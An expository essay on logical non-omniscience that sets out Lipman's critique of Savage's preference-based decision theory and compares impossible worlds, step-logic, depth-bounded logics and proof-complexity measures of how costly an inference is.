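# Resource-bounded reasoning as a model of logical non-omniscience, and why preference-based decision theory struggles to represent it

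## Logical omniscience and decision theory based on preferences

An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No person is logically omniscient. Someone can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing the theorems that follow from them. The natural explanation is that deduction takes time, memory and effort, and that people stop when these run out. Deduction under these limits is *resource-bounded reasoning*, which is part of the larger subject of bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for rational behaviour within the limits of the information and computing power that an organism actually has.

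Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, and decision theory, the formal study of choice, should both help describe such an agent, but their standard forms make the agent logically omniscient. In both, this assumption is built into the notion of a possible state of the world, and it is hard to remove. The economist Barton Lipman built a decision theory without it in the 1990s, but found that the most natural model of limited reasoning, an agent who deduces until a budget runs out, does not fit easily into that theory.

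### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The usual model of knowledge starts with the set of worlds that are possible as far as the agent can tell. The agent knows a statement p if p is true in every world in the set. For someone who has not looked out of the window, the set includes both rainy and dry worlds. Looking outside removes one kind, so the person then knows whether it is raining.

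The trouble comes from a further assumption, that each world is a complete and consistent description. Complete means that every statement is either true or false there, and consistent means that the true ones do not contradict each other. Suppose that q follows logically from p. Then:

1. The agent knows p, so p is true in every world that the agent considers possible.
2. Each of these worlds is complete and consistent, so none of them can make p true and q false.
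3. So q is true in every world that the agent considers possible, which is to say that the agent knows q.

Lipman (1997), in *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, gives essentially this derivation and credits the logician Jaakko Hintikka with naming the result the problem of logical omniscience in 1975. The derivation ignores the length of the proof from p to q. If p is a list of axioms and q is a theorem whose shortest proof fills a thousand pages, an agent who knows p immediately knows q. Lipman finds this property attractive for studying ideal reasoners but unpalatable as an assumption about real people.

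### States, acts and preferences

Decision theory starts from choices. The version relevant here comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) introduces the theory's terms with the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
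|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

The columns are *states of the world*, descriptions that leave out nothing relevant to the decision. A set of states is an *event*. The cells are *consequences*, which can be anything that may happen to the person. Each row is an *act*, which for Savage is just a function that assigns a consequence to every state. He saw no point in distinguishing acts that have the same consequences in every state, and this turns out to matter a good deal.

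The theory starts from a person's ranking of the acts. Savage wanted to infer this ranking from decisions and distrusted answers to introspective questions. To learn which of two eggs someone thinks more likely to be good, he would offer a dollar for a correct guess, promise to replace both eggs with good ones either way, and watch which egg the person picks.

Savage treats the effect of information in the same spirit. A person's *conditional preferences* are the ranking she has on learning that some event B obtains. Her conditional preference between two acts is her preference between them after both are altered to yield the same thing in every state outside B. One of Savage's postulates guarantees that this preference doesn't depend on how the acts are altered. The postulate is based on what he calls the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew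 that the Republican candidate would win, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would, should buy it without waiting for the election.

Savage states seven postulates in all. The ranking has to be complete and transitive, for example, and if a person would rather stake a penny on one event than on another, the choice must stay the same when the prize is a dollar. From the postulates he proves a *representation theorem*. If a person's preferences satisfy them, there is a probability P for events and a utility u for consequences such that the person ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility. For an act with finitely many possible consequences c, the expected utility is

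EU(f) = Σ P(f yields c) × u(c).

Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from the preference ranking. An older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the probabilities as given, like the odds in a lottery, and derives only the utilities.

The theorem shows that the person chooses *as if* multiplying utilities by probabilities. The utility and probability functions describe a pattern of choices, and the proof does not show that they exist in the person's mind. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, relies heavily on this reading. Critics often complain that models of bounded rationality have the agent manage its own limits optimally, which is a harder problem than the one it supposedly could not solve. Lipman holds that this complaint no longer applies if the model only represents preferences,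 because the complicated task is then "simply our representation of whatever it is the agent in fact manages to do".

### The box and the blackboard

One might hope that a theory with so few commitments about what goes on in the head would be safe from the problem of omniscience. Lipman's main example shows why it is not. An experimenter offers an agent a choice between $100 and a box. The box, the experimenter explains, contains f(1) dollars, and on a blackboard stands the definition of f:

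f(x) = 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and f(x) = 200 otherwise.

So the box is empty if the digit is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Lipman stipulates that it holds $200. The agent can see the function's definition and in that sense knows the function, but a real person would not know its value at 1.

In Savage's terms, the $100 is a constant act, with the same consequence in every state. To capture the agent's doubt, the box would have to be an act that yields nothing in the states where the digit is a 1 and $200 in the others. But states are consistent descriptions, so if the digit is not a 1, it is not a 1 in any state that includes the ordinary definition of a square root. The box then yields $200 in every state, and by Savage's rule for telling acts apart, it is the same act as a sure $200. The agent's doubt cannot even be represented as a probability, because the box is empty in no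 state and there is no event to assign the probability to.

The choice between the box and $100 would not reveal this doubt. Suppose an agent has computed nothing, considers the ten possible digits equally likely, and is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff. It values the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180, so it prefers the box to $100, as an omniscient agent does. The two agents choose differently when the box is priced between $180 and $200. At $190, the omniscient agent buys the box and gains $10, while the other refuses because it expects to lose $10 on average.

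That refusal is strong evidence, because an agent cannot refuse if it satisfies Savage's postulates on consistent states, prefers more money to less and believes what is written on the blackboard. On those states the purchase carries no risk, so even an agent who strongly dislikes risk must buy. Buying is much weaker evidence in the other direction, since the buyer may have worked out the digit, enjoy gambling or have a hunch that the digit is a 7.

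The standard treatment of conditional preferences also assumes logical omniscience. In it, learning something means ruling out states. Two logically equivalent pieces of information rule out the same states, so the agent must have the same preferences after learning either one. For example, the announcement that the box contains f(1) dollars, where f is the function on the blackboard, is equivalent to the announcement that it contains $200, but hardly anyone would react to both in the same way. Lipman counts such cases as framing effects, in which the form of the information changes the decision. He leaves aside framing effects in which the agent sees that two descriptions are equivalent but still reacts to them differently.

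Savage was aware of this problem. His list of things a person might be uncertain about includes the decimal expansion of π, though he calls that example a little anomalous because hard enough thinking would settle it. In a footnote, he accepts that a person whose behaviour is logical cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition. Elsewhere he remarks that anyone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand and would have no use for studying mathematics. He accepted this implication because he meant his postulates mainly as a way to check one's own decisions for consistency, just as people who make logical mistakes can use logic to check their reasoning. He thought both logic and his own theory were crude predictors of behaviour.

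### Impossible worlds

If consistent worlds leave no room for the agent's doubt, the obvious remedy is to admit inconsistent ones. Lipman credits Hintikka, among others, with observing that anyone who models knowledge with worlds must either accept omniscience or allow some of the worlds to be logically inconsistent. Hintikka called the inconsistent ones "impossible possible worlds", or *impossible worlds* for short, because they are logically impossible but the agent considers them possible.

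The box example needs only ten worlds, one for each digit. Nine of them are impossible, but the agent has done no computation and cannot tell which nine. If it gives each world a probability of one tenth, the box is worth $180, and refusing to pay $190 is ordinary expected-utility maximization. Allowing impossible worlds blocks the second line in the derivation of omniscience, because a world may now make p true and q false even though q follows from p.

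An impossible world is one that cannot be described in full without contradiction. If it is raining today, a description of a dry day is false, but one can fill in the details consistently. Lipman contrasts this with an impossible world in which multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is not 200.

The remedy doesn't settle which impossible worlds the model should contain. The simplest policy would be to keep Savage's theory and enlarge the set of states until it contains every description, consistent or not. Lipman gives several reasons against this, one of which is the number of acts the agent would have to rank. In Savage's theory, an agent ranks every act, meaning every function from states to consequences. In the √2 example only one state is really possible, so an act is a sum of money. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and for all it knows each could take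 any value, the model needs at least 100,000 states by Lipman's count. An act is then a list of at least that many sums of money, one for each state. (His count is modest, since there would be 10^10,000 states if each one specified all the digits.) He says it seems odd to study an agent of limited powers by having it compare a vastly larger set of alternatives.

His next reason is that the worlds the model needs can be hard to justify. Suppose the blackboard instead shows f(x) = 200x, and an agent who understands multiplication somehow fails to see that f(1) = 200. The model now needs a world in which 200 times 1 is not 200. In the √2 example, the ten digits were natural candidates, but nothing similar guides the choice here. It is hard to say what entitles the modeller to include this world, or which wrong product it should contain.

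Lipman thinks the most important difficulty may concern conditional preferences. Savage's method needs well-behaved preferences given any event, but some events are absurd once the states include impossible worlds. For example, an agent choosing among three envelopes has no sensible way to rank them after learning that a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

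The number of acts is the weakest of these reasons, because Savage's postulates already require infinitely many states and a ranking of all the acts defined on them, and anyone who can accept that idealization can probably accept a larger one. The envelopes raise a more serious problem. Savage defines conditional preference in terms of events and derives probabilities from bets on events, so his method itself is damaged if it includes an event on which nobody could have sensible conditional preferences. Lipman's own solution is to keep the consistent states and the ordinary acts, and to construct the impossible worlds from the agent's preferences as part of the representation.

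### Savage's doubt

While writing his book, Savage noticed that the effort of thinking raises a problem for his postulate about prizes. A person who guesses carelessly for a penny may think harder for a dollar and change the guess, which violates the postulate. Savage proposed to pretend that thinking takes no effort, though he admitted that this is far from the truth in complicated situations. He thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as another act on which the person must decide. But deciding how much to calculate may itself take calculation, and Savage suspected, without having explored the idea carefully, that any formal attempt would end in a fruitless regress.

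Savage returned to the matter in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowances within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would entail paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

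The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the published article misprints Savage's passage, and takes the wording from his draft. The philosopher Ian Hacking reported the passage in 1967, as did Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane in 2012. Lipman also quotes it, but replaces the words about the cost of thinking with an ellipsis. In this shortened version, Savage doubts whether decision theory can do without omniscience at all, while in the full sentence he doubts only whether the theory can account for the cost of deduction. An agent might fall short of omniscience for reasons other than cost, such as lacking a rule of inference, so a theory could answer the question in Lipman's version without answering Savage's.

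Savage offered no proof, and not everyone shared his pessimism. Hacking thought the problem applied to logical consequence in general, not just to π. In the 1972 edition of his book, Savage added a note that Hacking had argued that a formal theory could include mathematical uncertainty. Hacking's argument started a separate line of work on probabilities for mathematical statements.

### Other reasons to refuse the box

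An agent may refuse to buy the box for $190 without having failed at any deduction. Suppose it believes a false report that a thief emptied the box this morning. Its refusal then follows correctly from a false premise. Ordinary consistent states can represent this case, because a world in which a thief emptied the box is coherent, though not actual. We can therefore infer non-omniscience from a refusal only if the agent believes what the experimenter tells it.

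Unawareness differs from logical non-omniscience. An agent is unaware of a proposition if it has never thought of it, as when someone buys a house without considering that a railway company might lay a line past it. The buyer has no opinion about the railway, not even that it is unlikely, and a question from a friend would be enough to make the buyer aware of it. A logically non-omniscient agent asked about the 10,000th digit of √2 can list the ten candidates and say how likely it finds each, but the question brings it no closer to the answer. David Kreps modelled agents who value flexibility because they recognize that they have not foreseen every possibility. He did this by extending the set of states, and Lipman notes unexpected technical similarities between that analysis and his own.

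Once we set aside misinformation and unawareness, the remaining case is an agent who has true information and is considering the relevant proposition, but has not carried the deduction far enough. Can its limited computation serve as its logic, so that a definite relation between what it learns and what it infers captures where it stops? And could an observer work out that relation from the agent's choices alone?

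## Two ways to limit deduction: fewer rules or fewer steps

An agent can miss a consequence of what it knows because it lacks a rule of inference that the proof needs, or because it has every rule but stops too early. A student who has never learned to argue from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p" will miss some easy conclusions however long she thinks. Another student knows how to find out whether 1,000,003 is prime but can't do it in ten seconds. Neither student is logically omniscient, but the difference between them changes the formal structure of what they infer, and Lipman's difficulty with budgets comes from that structure.

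### Closure and budgets

Suppose an agent has a fixed list of rules, each leading from finitely many premises to one conclusion. For any set of statements Γ, let D(Γ) consist of the statements in Γ and every conclusion that some rule yields from premises in Γ. Applying D once represents one step of deduction, in which the agent applies every rule it can. D^k(Γ) is the result of k steps.

*Rule-limited inference* allows any number of steps. An agent that starts from Γ believes every statement that is in D^k(Γ) for some k, and falls short of omniscience only because its list of rules is incomplete. *Step-limited inference* stops after a fixed number of steps k. The agent believes exactly the statements in D^k(Γ), even if its list of rules is complete.

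Three properties help to compare the two. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013), in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, use the name "Tarski consequence relation" for a relation that has all of them:

- Reflexivity: the agent infers every statement from itself.
- Monotonicity: extra premises never cost the agent a conclusion.
- Cut: if the agent infers B from Γ, and infers C from Γ together with B, then it infers C from Γ alone.

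Cut means that the agent can use its own intermediate conclusions as freely as its premises. With monotonicity, it implies transitivity of inference. Suppose an agent infers B from A, and C from B. By monotonicity it infers C from A and B together, so by Cut it infers C from A alone.

Rule-limited inference has all three properties. Cut holds because a proof of B from Γ can be followed by a proof of C from Γ and B. The combined proof is longer, but this agent has no limit on proof length. Its beliefs are closed under its rules, which means that applying the rules again adds nothing, so it is omniscient about a weaker logic. If its only rule is modus ponens, which leads from p and "if p then q" to q, the agent never makes the first student's missing inference, but it will follow a chain of a million conditionals to the end.

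Step-limited inference keeps reflexivity, because D never removes a statement. It also keeps monotonicity, because a larger set contains the premises of every rule that a smaller set could trigger. It can lose Cut and transitivity, and the smallest example is an agent that will come up repeatedly below, the *chain reasoner*. It has two rules, "from a infer b" and "from b infer c", and a budget of one step:

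| The chain reasoner starts from | After one step it believes | Does it reach c? |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | No |
| b | b, c | Yes |

So an agent limited to one step of deduction infers b from a and c from b, but it doesn't infer c from a, because inferring b uses up its only step. If someone tells it b, it can use that step to infer c.

The failure is not peculiar to this example. If the budget is at least one step and ever makes a difference, Cut fails somewhere. To see why, suppose that some statement C appears in D^(k+1)(Γ) but not in D^k(Γ). A rule then leads to C from finitely many statements that the agent does infer from Γ in k steps. If Cut held, the agent could add these statements to Γ one at a time without gaining any conclusions. But once all of them are premises, C is one step away, so the agent would have had to infer C from Γ in the first place. A step-limited relation therefore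 satisfies Cut only if k steps always exhaust the rules, in which case the limit does nothing. (Transitivity between single statements can survive by luck, for example if every rule that the budget cuts off needs several premises at once.)

### An additive law

The step-limited agent obeys a weaker law in place of Cut. If j steps lead from Γ to B, and k steps lead from Γ and B together to C, then j + k steps are enough to get from Γ to C.

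This holds because after j steps the agent has everything in Γ and also B, which includes at least the premises that the second stretch of reasoning needs. By monotonicity, k more steps then yield C. For the chain reasoner, j and k are both 1, and with a budget of two steps it reaches c from a. The sum j + k is only an upper bound, since there may be a shorter route to C that avoids B.

Therefore, no single step-limited relation fully describes such an agent. The law connects relations with different budgets, so someone who knows only what the agent infers with a budget of one cannot apply it within that relation.

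All of this assumes, for convenience, that in one step the agent applies every applicable rule, however many there are. One could instead count each application as a separate step, which is closer to how a person works through a proof. Suppose that the chain reasoner also has the rule "from a infer d". If it is limited to one application, it can get from a to b or from a to d, but not to both, so what it believes depends on which rule it tries first. Its search order can also break monotonicity. If it always tries "from x infer y" first, it reaches b from a alone, but given both a and x it uses its one application to infer y and does not reach b.

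The additive law still holds after this change if the relation records which conclusions have a proof of at most k applications, since one can still put two proofs end to end. But then the relation describes what the agent could reach, and the agent will usually reach only part of it. Deriving several intermediate conclusions also takes longer. If C needs five of them and each takes ten applications, deriving all five may take fifty applications, whereas ten steps would be enough if the agent could work on all five at once.

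### Konolige's deduction model

One of the early models of a reasoner with limited logical ability limits the rules of deduction. Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, and at length in his thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984), gave an agent an initial set of beliefs in an internal language and a process for deriving some, though not necessarily all, of their logical consequences. He had robots in mind, but the model fits any reasoner whose beliefs we are willing to represent as a list of sentences. It does not need possible worlds. The agent believes a statement if it is on the initial list or the rules produce it.

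The rules can be almost anything, but the agent applies them until nothing new follows. Its inference is therefore transitive, meaning that if the rules take it from a to b and from b to c, they also take it from a to c. So no choice of rules turns it into the chain reasoner. The only way to stop it at b is to remove a rule that leads from b to c, and then it can't reach c from b either.

This limits the model's ability to describe agents who run out of time, but not agents who never learned a rule or refuse to use one. The model also suits a program that exhaustively searches a small stock of rules, because such a program ends up with the closed set.

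### Step-logic

Jennifer Drapkin (later Elgot-Drapkin) and Donald Perlis objected to closure. In *Step-Logics*, they proposed studying everyday reasoning through the steps an agent has taken at a given time, rather than through all the conclusions it will ever reach. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990), they call the collection of those conclusions the "final tray" and complain that most theories of limited reasoning merely put fewer things on it. Konolige's model is one of their examples, because it assumes closure and leaves out the effort of deduction.

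One of their motivating problems involves Dudley, who must save Nell from an approaching train. Every second he spends planning leaves him one less second to act. They don't solve this problem, but it shows why the conclusions he would eventually reach are of little use to him.

In step-logic, each belief belongs to a numbered step. The agent starts at step 0 with no beliefs. At each later step it may receive observations, and it applies all its rules to the beliefs of the previous step. If p and "if p then q" are beliefs at step 5, q is a belief at step 6. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis set out a series of such systems and studied two of them closely.

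The simplest system derives only tautologies, statements of propositional logic that are true whether their parts are true or false. The agent keeps all its old beliefs and receives the axioms gradually, short ones first, so it has finitely many beliefs at any step. It eventually derives every tautology, but it hasn't derived them all at any finite step. If we give such an agent its premises at the start and stop it after k further steps, we get the step-limited relation defined above, which obeys the additive law but isn't transitive. Step-logic itself doesn't fix k, and Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis think of the passage of time more as a fact about reasoning than as a weakness of the reasoner.

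A single step can also require a lot of computation. When they ran this system on a personal computer of the period, the number of beliefs seriously slowed the program at a very early step.

The most elaborate system gives the agent a clock, beliefs about its own past beliefs, and a way to drop beliefs that contradict each other. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis apply it to a problem from Robert Moore, in which a person concludes that he has no brother because he would know if he had one. The agent cannot consult its beliefs while it is forming them, so its rule is "if I did not believe a moment ago that I have a brother, I have none". Suppose that from step 1 the agent holds this rule and believes that if P is true then it has a brother, and that it observes P at step 4. Their inference rules then produce the following sequence.

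| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has the rule and the conditional, and no opinion about a brother |
| 2 | It notes that it did not believe at step 1 that it has a brother |
| 3 | It concludes that it has no brother |
| 4 | It observes P |
| 5 | It concludes from P that it has a brother, while still believing that it has none |
| 6 | It notes the contradiction |
| 7 | The belief that it has no brother is gone, and P still supports the belief that it has one |

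This agent violates monotonicity as well as transitivity, since it loses a conclusion when it learns P. The example also shows why a step-by-step model can tolerate a contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from contradictory premises, so an agent whose beliefs were closed under classical logic would believe every statement at step 5. The step-logic agent has derived only a few statements by then, and it removes the belief that caused the contradiction before it derives much else.

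Timing matters even more in the puzzle of the three wise men, which *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* models in this way. Each man has to work out the colour of a spot on his own forehead, partly from the others' silence, which is evidence only if they have had enough time to think. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis point out that solutions without a clock assume omniscient reasoners and so miss much of the point of the puzzle.

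### Algorithms and courses of thought

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi took a more general approach in 1994 with *algorithmic knowledge*. Their agent has data and an algorithm for answering questions. The agent knows a statement algorithmically if the algorithm returns "yes" when run on the data and the statement. The algorithm can also return "unknown".

This framework does not itself limit either rules or steps, because the algorithm can be anything. An algorithm that applies a list of rules until nothing new follows makes the agent rule-limited and its inference transitive. An algorithm that stops after one step can reproduce the chain reasoner. Even reflexivity is optional, since the algorithm may answer "cannot tell" about a statement in its data. The framework can describe almost any reasoner, but the definition of algorithmic knowledge alone implies hardly anything about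 what an agent infers. That depends on added conditions, such as a requirement that the algorithm's answers be correct.

Ho Ngoc Duc (1997) wanted to avoid omniscience without making the agent look incompetent. An agent in his logic may know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, but it can come to know q by thinking. He expresses this with an operator meaning "after some course of thought". The agent's current knowledge need not be closed under any rule. But what it can come to know is transitive, at least for facts that don't change while it thinks, because a course of thought that leads to B can be followed by one that leads from B to C. The operator doesn't specify how long the course of thought is, so it allows any finite amount of thinking.

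In Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper's logic, an agent that believes the premises of an n-step proof can come to believe the conclusion after n steps of reasoning. For a fixed n, this is step-limited inference with worlds in place of lists of sentences. The worlds may be impossible, and a step of reasoning takes the agent from a world where the premises hold to one where the conclusion also holds. Reasoning for m steps and then n steps amounts to reasoning for m + n steps, so the additive law holds here too.

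Anthia Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets also use impossible worlds, but they treat each application of a rule as an action that uses up some of the agent's cognitive capacity. The amount can differ from rule to rule, and the agent can apply a rule only if it has enough capacity left. If inferring b from a takes 2 units and inferring c from b takes 3, an agent with a capacity of 4 can make either inference alone but not both in a row. Transitivity fails, as it does for the chain reasoner. The additive law now applies to the units used, so an agent with a capacity of 5 can get from a to c.

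### Counting suppositions

Step counts treat a long run of trivial inferences as hard, but most people would find it easier to follow twenty simple inferences in a row than to keep track of a case within a case. In *Depth-bounded Boolean logics*, D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay instead measure the difficulty of an inference by its depth, which is the number of suppositions it has to nest inside one another. They call information that an agent only supposes for the sake of argument "virtual", to distinguish it from information the agent actually holds.

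At depth 0 the agent makes no suppositions, so only information that it actually holds can serve as a premise (*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, 2022). Each statement is true, false or undetermined, where "undetermined" means that the agent has no information about it. Each inference rule follows from the truth table of a single connective. For example, the agent infers q from "p or q" and "not p", and it infers "p or q" from p.

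Consider an inference that D'Agostino and colleagues use as their example. The premises are "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r", and the conclusion is r. At depth 0 the agent is stuck. It could use "if p then r" if it knew whether p was true, or if it knew that r was false, but it knows neither. The other two premises are no better. At depth 1 it can reason by cases:

1. Suppose that p is true. Then r follows from "if p then r".
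2. Suppose that p is false. Then q follows from "p or q", and r follows from "if q then r".
3. Either way r is true, so the agent concludes r without having found out whether p is true.

Depth 0 is a case of rule-limited inference. The agent cannot reason by cases, but it applies its other rules as many times as it can. D'Agostino and colleagues state that the depth-0 consequence relation satisfies reflexivity, monotonicity and Cut. They also show how to decide, in time proportional to n², whether a conclusion follows, where n is the total length of the premises and the conclusion. Given p and a chain of a thousand conditionals that starts from p, the agent can derive the last consequent at depth 0.

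This agent's inference is transitive, but it still cannot infer "if p then r" from "if p then q" and "if q then r", because it has no information about p. It needs depth 1 to make that inference. If it supposes p, it gets q and then r, and if it supposes "not p", then "if p then r" is true by its truth table.

Above depth 0, D'Agostino and colleagues define two versions of the logic, and whether inference remains transitive depends on the version. In the weak version, A follows from Γ at depth k if there is some B such that A follows at depth k − 1 both from Γ with B and from Γ with "not B". The agent must choose B from a permitted set, such as the parts of the premises and conclusion. With this set, testing whether A follows takes time of order n^(k+2) for a fixed k, and as k grows the relation approaches full classical propositional logic. D'Agostino and colleagues note that for a fixed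 k the relation does not in general satisfy Cut, the transitivity condition.

An example of theirs makes the failure concrete. It has six premises, with → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not":

- p → (p → A)
- ¬p → (¬p → B)
- q → (q → ¬A)
- ¬q → (¬q → ¬B)
- q → (B → C)
- ¬q → (A → C)

The repeated conditions prevent the agent from arguing backwards, for example from ¬A to ¬p, without a supposition. The agent gets A by supposing p and B by supposing ¬p, so it infers "A or B" at depth 1. If "A or B" is then added to the premises, C also follows at depth 1. If q is true, A is false, so B is true and C follows. If q is false, B is false, so A is true and C follows again. But C does not follow at depth 1 from the six original premises if the agent may use only parts of the premises and the conclusion, since "A or B" is not among these parts. It does follow at depth 2, where the agent makes suppositions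 about q inside each supposition about p.

This is the chain reasoner's problem in propositional logic. Depths add up as steps do (1 + 1 = 2), provided the same formulas can be used as suppositions throughout.

The strong version lets the agent finish a pair of cases, write down the result and begin the next pair with its full allowance. Depth then counts only suppositions that are open at the same time. If the agent may write down any formula, it can write down "A or B" and reach C at depth 1, and the relation satisfies Cut. To satisfy Cut, the chain reasoner would likewise need a fresh step whenever it reached a new conclusion.

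But Cut is hard to combine with a real limit. If the agent can write down and suppose any formula, depth 1 already yields all of classical propositional logic, so greater depths add nothing. If it can write down and suppose only parts of the premises and the conclusion, the time needed stays at order n^(2k+2), but Cut holds only when the intermediate conclusion is one of these parts. If the agent can write down any formula but suppose only these parts, the resulting relation satisfies Cut. D'Agostino and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that this relation can be computed in reasonable time. They suspect that relations satisfying full Cut may not be suitable for approximating classical logic.

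All of this concerns propositional logic, which cannot express that something holds for every number. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines how to extend depth-bounded reasoning to statements with "all" and "some", with a corresponding hierarchy of approximations and rules of deduction.

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, also measure effort by how deeply cases are nested, but they apply this measure to beliefs. A statement is in level k if the agent can confirm it with at most k effort, where each unit of effort allows one more nested supposition about a simple statement. The agent stores its information as separate pieces and can combine them only in very limited ways at level 0.

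Their definitions imply that transitivity can fail even at level 0. Suppose that the agent has learned separately that a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, and that it is in Leeds. At level 0 it believes the conjunction, "the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, and it is in Leeds". If someone then told it this conjunction, it would also believe at level 0 that the meeting is on Monday in Leeds or on Tuesday in Leeds. Without being told, it needs level 1 to reach this conclusion, because it has to suppose that the meeting is on Monday and then that it is not. The announcement combines two pieces of information that the agent had kept separate. Depth 0 and level 0 both allow no suppositions, but only depth 0 is transitive.

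Klassen and colleagues describe what an agent would believe if it spent a given amount of effort. They leave some other mechanism to determine how much effort a situation warrants.

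## The problem of saying which inferences are too costly

A budget limits an agent only if each inference uses up some of it, and the models above measure that use in different units: rounds of deduction, single applications of a rule, units of cognitive capacity, or suppositions nested inside one another. An inference can require a lot by one measure and nothing by another. Following a chain of a thousand conditionals, for example, takes a thousand rounds of deduction but no suppositions. We therefore have to choose a measure before we can say which inferences exceed an agent's budget. The obvious place to look for one is proof complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how long proofs have to be.

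### One theorem in several proof systems

The pigeonhole principle states that if n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two of them share a hole. For any particular n, one can write this in propositional logic with one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, so three pigeons and two holes need six variables. The denial of the principle consists of nine statements. Three have the form "pigeon 1 is in hole A or in hole B", and six have the form "pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in hole A". Proving the principle means deriving a contradiction from these nine statements.

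*Resolution* is one system for such derivations. Every line is a clause, a list of alternatives such as "p or not q or r", and the main rule derives "C or D" from "p or C" and "not p or D". A derivation is a refutation if it ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true. *The intractability of resolution* (Haken 1985) proves that the shortest resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, so their length is not bounded by any polynomial in the length of the formulas.

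*Frege systems* are the usual textbook proof systems, with a few axiom schemes and modus ponens, and their lines can be formulas of any shape. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that the principle has polynomial-size proofs in these systems. His proof adds the pigeons one at a time and counts the holes they occupy. If no two pigeons share a hole, each new pigeon raises the count, so n + 1 pigeons would occupy n + 1 holes, but there are only n. The hard part is expressing the count in short formulas, since propositional logic has no numbers. Buss does this with a method from circuit design for adding binary numbers.

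An earlier argument by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Its length depends on whether the reasoner may introduce abbreviations.

| Proof | Size for n holes |
|---|---|
| Any resolution proof | Exponential in n |
| Cook and Reckhow's argument with abbreviations | At most of order n^7 |
| The same argument with the abbreviations written out | Of order n^4 × 3^n |
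| Buss's counting argument, also without abbreviations | At most of order n^20 |

Writing out the abbreviations hardly changes the number of lines, but it makes some of them enormously long. The third proof is therefore manageable for an agent with a limit on lines but far too long for one with a limit on symbols. Buss thinks the number of symbols is the more relevant measure. That number also depends heavily on how the argument is written out. *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss 2015) gives a version of Cook and Reckhow's argument without abbreviations whose size lies between polynomial and exponential.

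A modeller can reply that the proof system is a fact about the agent. Most modern programs that test whether a propositional formula can be true use resolution, according to *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019). The pigeonhole principle is hard for a program that uses only resolution, but obvious to a person who can count. Among Frege systems, the kind taught in textbooks, the choice of system changes proof sizes at most polynomially, so a model that ignores polynomial differences need not specify which one the agent uses.

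We can't avoid choosing a proof system by calling an inference costly if its proof is long in every system, because every theorem is an axiom of some system. We also don't know of a best system to use as a standard. Krajíček recounts in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that Cook and Reckhow reduced the question of whether any system has polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies to a central open question in complexity theory. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time, and the open question is whether every "no" to these questions has such a proof too.

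### Short proofs that are hard to find

The proof that 8,051 is not prime fits on one line, 83 × 97 = 8,051, and checking it takes one multiplication. But someone who looks for a factor by trying the primes in order will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. The length of a proof measures the work of checking it, but an agent who hasn't seen the proof also has to find it.

Theorists allow more time for a proof search when even the shortest proof is long, since it would be unreasonable to expect a quick one. They call a proof system *automatizable* if some algorithm finds a proof of every provable formula in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the length of the formula and s is the length of its shortest proof. The algorithm need not find the shortest proof.

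Atserias and Müller proved that resolution is not automatizable unless P = NP. This equation would mean that there is a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from an arbitrary formula F of a standard kind and the question of whether F is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of truth values makes it true. This question is as hard as any in NP. From F, Atserias and Müller construct a second formula G, which in essence claims that F has a short refutation. There are two cases:

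- If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so G makes a false claim, and G itself has a short refutation. One takes an assignment that makes F true and goes through the alleged refutation of F line by line. Each line must contain an alternative that is true under the assignment, but the last line is empty.
- If F is not satisfiable, G has no refutation shorter than roughly 2^√r, where r is now the length of G.

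An algorithm that found short refutations whenever they exist would therefore reveal whether F is satisfiable. The short refutation of G is hard to find because it uses the solution to a hard problem.

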